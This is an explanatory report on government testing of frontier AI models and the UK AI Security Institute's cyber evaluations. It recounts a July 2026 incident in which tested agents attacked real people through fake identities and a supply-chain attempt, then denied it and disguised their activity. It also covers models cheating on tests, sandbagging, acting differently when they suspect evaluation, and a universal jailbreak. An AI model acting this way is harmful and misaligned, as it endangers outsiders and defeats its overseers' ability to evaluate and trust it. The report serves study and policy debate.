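# Government testing of frontier AI models and societal resilience to AI risks

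## What governments can test, and what they can prepare for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions, draft letters and operate a computer, while a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess. Governments began testing frontier models themselves in 2023. Some now also require developers, the companies that build the models, to run their own tests.

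The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which founded the first state-backed body for this work, called "frontier" a contested term and included narrow systems in the institute's scope where the potential for harm was high. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. A threshold would let a company know in advance whether a rule covers its model, but it would become less useful over time. Developers now improve models partly by using more computing power when the models are run, which a limit on training power does not count (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

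Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, malfunction and the effects of widespread use. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. Criminals already use models to run scams and attack computer networks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

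An AI model can malfunction and cause harm that nobody intended. It may invent a fact, write faulty code or give misleading advice. In the extreme case, people lose control of the model and have no clear way to regain it.

Widespread use of an AI model can cause harm even when the model works as its developer intended. Employers may hire fewer junior writers, and people may stop checking its output. If hospitals, banks and schools all depend on one model, a single fault can affect all of them at once. Bengio and colleagues call these systemic risks, but a plainer name would avoid confusion with the phrase's different meaning in EU law.

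### From test to release

In this example, a company has just finished training a model called Heron. The model and its scores are invented, but real testers use the methods.

Some weeks before the launch, the company lets a government institute work with Heron, an arrangement called pre-deployment access. In Britain this access depends on agreement with the company, and the AI Security Institute, as the 2023 body is now called, counts it among its main resources. Agreement between institute and company may not be enough. The Trump administration asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

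The testers begin with a capability evaluation, which measures what Heron can do, even if it would refuse to do it for an ordinary customer, so they want a version that does not refuse. They start with automated tasks because these run quickly. The institute had built more than 80 of these tasks to test for cyber misuse when it wrote *Our Research Agenda*, and the hardest require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. Suppose Heron solves 30 of 80.

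The testers now give Heron hacking tools, better instructions, more computing time and several attempts at each task, and the count rises from 30 to 55. This effort to draw out the most a model can do is called elicitation. A criminal group with months to spare will make the same effort after the launch, so a tester who stopped at 30 would have misled the government. Specialists in hacking and in AI then probe Heron by hand. The AI Security Institute found that automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that probing by specialists gives a better picture of what a sophisticated attacker could do.

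Even 55 is only a lower bound, because researchers have seen models perform below their real ability in tests, a behavior they call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The score also means little without a comparison. If a beginner with a search engine could do the same damage, Heron adds no risk, so the institute planned studies comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

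The testers next run a safeguard evaluation, which tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from misusing the model. For this, they switch to the version that customers will get. In one real exercise, the institute and other parts of the British government wrote requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded the requests many times, gave them to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or substantial help. Suppose Heron gives substantial help 4% of the time.

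That figure applies to a casual user who asks once and gives up. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its exercise covered only single text requests and measured only compliance. Determined people try again, breaking a request into harmless-looking steps or putting it in the past tense. Researchers have shown that switching to the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and found all of them vulnerable to such techniques, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

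The two results have to be interpreted together, because weak safeguards are a much more serious problem on a model that can break into company networks than on a less capable one. If Heron is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the safeguard score matters little, because users can remove the safeguards and the company cannot recall the files.

The company could now launch Heron as planned, repair the safeguards and ask for a second test, offer the model first to a small group of vetted organisations, or hold it back. In Britain, the company decides. The UK government wrote in 2023 that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and that the institute would neither designate any system as safe nor be responsible for release decisions. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained to the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's pre-release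 work had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Before Dodds spoke, a minister had told another member that a series of regulations applies to AI at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief.

Pre-release tests work best for misuse, because a tester can act as the attacker. They catch malfunctions less reliably. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Pre-release tests mostly cannot measure the effects of widespread use, such as how much people depend on a model, because the public does not have it yet. The UK government expected from the start to study these effects partly after release, through usage data and incident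 reports.

### Why a state would test at all

Developers already run both kinds of test, so a government needs a reason to repeat them. The UK government gave several reasons in its founding paper.

Developers have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests. A bad finding can delay a launch, and a company that waits for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. The UK government wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and it noted that outsiders could not verify what the companies found in-house. Tests also differ from company to company, with "no common standard in quality or consistency". If one developer spends an afternoon trying to elicit a capability and another spends a month, the second developer's failure to find it is stronger evidence that the model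 lacks it.

Some tests require knowledge that states keep secret. To judge whether an answer about a weapon would really help an attacker, for example, a tester has to know which details matter. The UK government concluded that only governments could run evaluations on national security.

Only this last argument seems to require a state, since a private laboratory could be independent of the developers and an industry body could make the tests uniform. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found a similar division. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risk was uncertain and third parties could be hurt. In aviation, they take a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private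 auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges the auditors. The study did not measure how well the checking works, so it offers modest support for copying the pattern.

The objections to government testing concern cost, delay and state power. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff, though this would cost little compared with what the industry spends. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, put the institute's funding at £80 million a year and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Delay keeps useful models from the public, including people who would use them for defence. A government that examines models in private also gains power over companies that outsiders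 cannot easily check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had not published it a month later. The administration later declined to produce key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

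### Five roles for a government

Arguments about "regulating AI" often run together five different jobs.

A government can test models itself, as the British institute does. The White House framework is also about testing, specifically of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A tester without legal powers can examine only what developers choose to show it.

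As a rule-maker, a government can legally require companies, for instance, to test models before release or report accidents. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing in September 2026. Britain has so far kept testing voluntary. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system that August but did not rule out a law. In December Metreweli called for independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law of that kind, according to Business Quarter. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models,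 and Reynolds feared that a country acting alone would lose access to them.

A government can leave testing to private auditors and supervise those auditors. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors check a company's management and security and run black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They would involve public bodies directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's workings. The main weakness of private auditing is that auditors may depend on the developers they test for income. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to use only evaluators that they do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on the findings. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs'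 safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before deployment. An earlier proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers and answers to a federal agency. An AI version without a similar overseer would leave the industry to check itself.

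A gatekeeper decides whether a model may be released, as a medicines regulator does with a drug. This is a much larger power than requiring a test. It needs a pass mark, but the UK government warned in 2023 that evaluations might neither find the limits of a model's capabilities nor confirm that its safeguards work. Gatekeeping may also discourage voluntary testing, since a developer has less reason to hand over a model early to a body that can block it.

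The remaining job is to build society's defences. The government does this by strengthening whatever the model might be used to attack, or whatever its failure would harm, without changing the model itself.

### A filter in the model, a check at the bank

Phishing shows how this differs from the other work. A phishing message is a deceptive email or text that tricks someone into giving up a password. Heron's developer could train the model to refuse to write such messages and add a filter to block any it still writes. Both are model-level measures, which act on the model or on who can use it. Restricted access and delayed release are also model-level measures.

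A bank could instead ask for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the customer's phone, so that a stolen password alone no longer opens the account. This is an example of societal adaptation, a change outside the model that reduces the expected harm from an AI capability even if the capability and how widely it has spread stay the same.

One company installs the filter once, and the customers of every bank benefit. The filter fails when a fraudster tells Heron that the message is for a staff training exercise, or uses an open-weight model with no filter. The login check works the same whether Heron, another model or a person wrote the message. But every bank has to install its own, the check inconveniences customers, and a persuasive caller may talk them into reading out the code as well. Bengio and colleagues list such checks among the measures that build societal resilience,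 a society's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from harm. But they found little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against harms from AI.

Testing can serve both. Suppose the institute finds that Heron, after proper elicitation, writes messages that fool trained bank staff. The developer can tighten the filter before launch. If someone tells the banks, they can introduce their planned login checks sooner. How long they have depends on how soon a model without Heron's safeguards can do the same. Channels for reporting even actual accidents are still limited. Of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

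## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models but has no legal power to demand access to them. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and it became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" because they wanted the institute to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. They said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its work has stayed broader than this suggests, and since the change it has published research on chatbots that flatter their users, persuasion and productivity at work, as well as on hacking and biology.

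The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In mid-2026 it put its funding at £66 million a year, less than the £80 million that the head of MI6 cited in December. It also counted more than 100 technical staff, up from a little over 30 two years earlier. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests, so they know what to ask a developer for, but they are also judging former colleagues. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to run OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and research director between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

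Pre-deployment testing began around the start of 2024. AISI has since announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft and voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such arrangements give it access that customers cannot buy, including to unreleased models and versions with their cyber safeguards switched off. Its staff have also attacked the internal monitoring systems that some companies use on their own models. No British law sets how long the institute has with a model, which version it gets, or what a company must do about a bad result.

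### Hidden flags

The institute's cyber tests start with capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a string of text, the flag, in a program or on a server, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. One challenge might require reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Another might require exploiting a flaw in a website or in a program's use of encryption. The suite had grown to 95 challenges in four tiers of difficulty by spring 2026, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

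No model could complete an expert-tier challenge before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time. The institute averaged five runs and allowed each up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. dig.watch gives its expert score as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison. That gap is too small to rank the two models, because Mythos Preview's own score changed by more than four points between two of the institute's reports. Both models scored much higher than two slightly older ones, GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

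The institute also uses such results to calculate a model's "time horizon". It estimates how long a human expert would need for each challenge, then works out the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

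The suite could still show that the newest models were better than the old ones, but it lacked tasks hard enough to show by how much. The longest challenge takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Experts timed themselves on little more than a third of the challenges, and the times for the rest are estimates.

### Whole networks

Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, but an intruder in a company's network has to chain dozens of actions, moving from machine to machine and recovering when something fails. To test whether a model can do this, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model has to attack on its own.

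The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, which contains deliberate weaknesses for it to find. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, while the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

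Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier checkpoint's result. The increase matters for any system that relies on pre-release tests, because a developer can keep training a model under the same name after the testers have finished with it. GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch, which cites the institute's first report on the model. The institute later gave the figure as 3 of 10.

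The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment in a plant. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI acknowledged that this was poor evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did not complete it.

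Models had now solved both ranges, and both were weakly defended. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The designers worked through the likely attacks in advance, had experts check the defences and left no deliberate way in. Zero Energy might therefore have been impossible to solve, unlike The Last Ones, which had a path built into it.

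Three OpenAI models tried it, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Press reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

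At those prices, a dozen runs of the newer model cost roughly $2,000. The range was the expensive part of the exercise, and the institute had hoped it would stay difficult for some time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the models "blew through" its new tests the first time the institute ran them.

How the two Astra models got into the network may matter more than how quickly they did it. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top level, if the model meets either of two tests. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened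 target when given only a broad goal. AISI thought Zero Energy supported a Critical rating for both models, mainly on the second test.

### What an undefended network can show

Nobody was defending any of these networks. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team watching them and responding. In a company with a security team, a burst of failed logins raises an alert, an analyst disconnects the machine, and the attack may end at step 5 of 32. The results therefore show that the models can plan and complete a long intrusion, but not that they can stay hidden, keep their access once someone notices, or do serious damage to a live network.

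Zero Energy was also artificial in that it was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Without users, the models had nobody to trick into giving up a password, but they also had less to navigate. More seriously, the institute made a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended. They had no login credentials or internet connection, but in effect they began as an intruder who already has a foothold. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test the two stages separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

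Stealth is the biggest gap in the British ranges, and there is some outside evidence on it. The AI security company Irregular ran its own tests on GPT-6 Astra and found near-perfect results on many single tasks. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. This appears to conflict with Zero Energy, probably because the two evaluators defined "hardened" differently. The nearly unchanged evasion score is the more useful finding because it covers what the British ranges left out.

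Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group, set out this argument in a review of the evidence on Mythos. It is a fair reason not to treat a high score as a forecast of disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the capability is harmless. The public got GPT-5.5 with safeguards that the institute's capability tests leave out, and victims do not always know or say how an intruder got in.

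The lack of defenders in the test is realistic for many organisations. A dental practice or a small charity has nobody watching its network overnight. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access. Criminals can get that access by buying stolen passwords. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

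The government has started looking for evidence outside simulations. According to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in practice, and both have been trying out frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. These trials will help to show what the models can do for defenders, but will reveal less about attackers, because real attackers don't take part in them.

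### Budgets, cheating and suspicion

A model's score depends partly on how much computing the tester allows. For its time-horizon estimates, the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per challenge so that it can compare models from different years on the same terms. It knows that this understates what the newest models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest challenges on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt when the institute removed the cap. Without a cap, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

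Even a limit of 100 million tokens may be too low to measure what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. The institute reported in July that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier models seem to be improving, because recent models benefit more from extra computing than older ones do. A failed test therefore may not show that a model is incapable of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the institute noted that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A successful run by a newer model costs $168, so an attacker can easily afford to spend ten times what the tester did.

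Cheating can push a score in the other direction. A model cheats when it completes a task without using the skill the task is meant to measure, for instance by reading the flag in a log file that a tester forgot to delete. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers overstate a model's ability if they count such a run as a success, but they may understate it if they discard the run, because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut.

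Zero Energy makes this harder to judge because its designers planned no route. In a range with a planted route, testers can compare the model's actions with that route. Zero Energy's designers hoped to see unexpected ways in, so testers have to read the record closely to tell a clever attack from an accident of the simulation. The records are long, since the median run by GPT-6 Astra lasted almost two days. The institute has released a tool called Transect to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against it. Close reading also matters for safety. During a routine cyber test that the institute disclosed in summer 2026, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

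Models may also suspect that they are being tested, sometimes with good reason. In an experiment in April, the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. AISI reported that the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of its staff and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

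AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it stays within its permissions when nobody seems to be checking. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching could pass the evaluation and then behave differently in use.

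The 96% figure counts how often the model raised the possibility, not how often it then changed its behaviour. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring behaviour change by examining the model's internal activity. It found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of which way the behaviour shifted or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the safety results for the effect of test awareness.

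One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched together with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate of misconduct in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

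Suspicion of being tested matters less for the Zero Energy result, because a model might hold back on a capability test but cannot fake a break-in. The Astra models succeeded on every completed run, so if they were holding anything back, their real ability is greater than the test showed. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A model's behaviour is harder to establish, and the usual remedy of close monitoring is becoming less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

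### What the findings changed

The institute's clearest effect on a company came from testing GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. Its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets round a model's refusals on many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. The institute then tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it, dig.watch reported, so the institute could not tell the public whether the changes worked.

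The institute's influence on GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to establish. It tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. OpenAI launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk cybersecurity help. It gave a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it said it would continue to monitor. The institute's findings may have encouraged these precautions, but OpenAI might well have taken them anyway, since it had already said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level for that model. The public learned of the institute's findings on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

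The government passes on the findings mainly as advice. The institute tracks how fast models are improving, and the NCSC turns this into guidance for businesses. After the Mythos Preview tests, AISI urged organisations to install security updates promptly, control access and keep proper logs. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told them to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin. The advice is sensible, but most of it would have applied equally in 2015. A hospital trust that already knew it should update its software now has more reason to hurry, but may lack the money or staff.

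### The argument over legal powers

Labour won the 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Parliament has not passed such a law, and the business secretary rejected the idea in December 2026. The institute still has to negotiate access to unreleased models.

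The GPT-5.5 case is probably the best argument for a change. The institute had no right to test the safeguards again after they were repaired, or to ask that the launch wait for a second test. A configuration problem is an innocent enough reason for a check to fail, but a company that did not want its repair examined could produce the same outcome by being slow.

Voluntary access can also end for reasons unrelated to a model's safety. The Trump administration, for example, asked American companies not to give the institute new models before release. Voluntary access also produces an uneven record, since only OpenAI's models have been tested on Zero Energy so far. The institute expects to test other companies' models on it, but until then nobody can say whether a rival's latest model is more or less dangerous. A law could require every frontier developer to submit its models to the same test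 on the same terms.

The institute depends on companies' goodwill, but its cyber work shows little sign of softened findings. It published the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, said it had not verified the repair, and disclosed its own errors with Zero Energy. Goodwill might still affect which tests a company agrees to, and outsiders would have no way of seeing that.

The main argument against legislation is that Britain has limited leverage. Its law can reach a company that sells a model in Britain, but the most important companies are American and can launch elsewhere first. If mandatory testing caused a delay, a developer might release its model in the United States and bring it to Britain some weeks later. The institute would then be testing a model that much of the world already had, including any attacker with an American account. The business secretary's worry about losing access supports the same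 conclusion. The leverage argument is less persuasive against a modest duty than against a demanding one, because a company has reason to spend a few days on testing to reach a large market.

Legislation would have a second drawback, which ministers mention less. The institute's most informative tests relied on access that legislators would struggle to specify in advance, such as a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, or a chance to attack a company's internal monitors. A developer that is helping willingly may provide this when asked, but one that is complying with a legal duty has every reason to ask its lawyers how little it can provide. A law that named particular tests would also soon be out of date, given that Zero Energy took five months to build and was beaten on the first attempt. Legislators could avoid that by granting a general power to request access, though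 companies would then object that they could not know what they were agreeing to.

Parliament could also reasonably want AISI to finish improving the security of its testing environment before making participation compulsory. Companies would be handing over their most valuable and most dangerous products to a body whose test agents had acted against real people and organisations. By October 2026 AISI had described changes to the environment's security and the work that remained.

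These objections are strongest against making the institute a gatekeeper for new models. They are weaker against a narrow right to test a model and retest it after a repair, with a duty on the company to explain publicly why it launched without waiting. That would have addressed the GPT-5.5 problem without asking the institute to declare any model safe, which it has refused to do since 2023. It would have done much less about Washington's request. If a British legal duty conflicted with the American government's wishes, an American company would probably follow its own government and delay its British launch if necessary.

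## The July 2026 incident in a British government test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to deceive and attack people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had set the agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks but connected them to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. AISI has found no resulting harm.

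### What the agents did

The exercise used seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words related to its task and found a public open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project had no link to the exercise, but the agent apparently treated it as connected and tried to get malicious code into it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on.

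The agent researched the human maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts, then created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. It also contacted people directly and tried to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. After someone warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

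The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious opened the code in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's one run with an unsanctioned action also involved credentials left by another agent.

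### Why the test allowed it

The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually did in such tests. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI said that such instructions had not clearly been necessary before for models with alignment training.

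A setup error made matters worse in a number of runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended limits as the only way to solve the challenge. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the error cannot be the whole explanation.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters. The institute has less excuse than an inexperienced tester, because all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

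The institute had also had a warning on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 27 July it notified three organisations whose systems its models had reached. The American law firm Lowenstein compared both incidents with this one. The institute's agents were on the open internet on 27 July too. Pausing to check the network settings would probably have caused little delay.

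### From the alarm to the October changes

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change on the public project. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day, the institute disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The activity had begun three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because the institute was not monitoring the evaluation in real time.

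The institute publicly disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after the alert. It had first told GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. The institute also announced that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents and investigates incidents, would independently review the incident, though the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope.

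The institute meanwhile paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work. The institute could now resume most of its testing, and it described the changes as a first phase.

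The outside review was still pending when the institute's researchers later published their own study of the model's behaviour, and they were still sharing transcripts with METR. The institute had also begun to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Such an audit is worth doing because Anthropic's search found incidents, the earliest from April, that the affected organisations had not noticed.

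### Whether the model knew

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had reasonably mistaken them for characters, better labelling might prevent a repeat. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

The researchers condensed the record of the run just before the attack into a summary of the kind that agents rely on during long tasks. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued from this summary, with a simulator standing in for the internet. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm anyone.

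After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The missing list of prohibitions therefore mattered, because an explicit ban prevented most attacks, while evidence about the target's identity had prevented none. The experiment may understate the value of a ban, since the researchers put it in the summary and a tester would normally put it in the agent's main instructions. But the ban still failed 12% of the time, which is too often when the target is a stranger.

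The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found was for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think this fits "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. Honest confusion would probably also have produced some bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

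Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### How realistic a test has to be

The argument for allowing some internet access is that real attackers have it, so a sealed test may understate what a model can do for them. Test awareness is also a problem in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis because it noticed the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 stopped attacking partly because it realised someone might be evaluating it.

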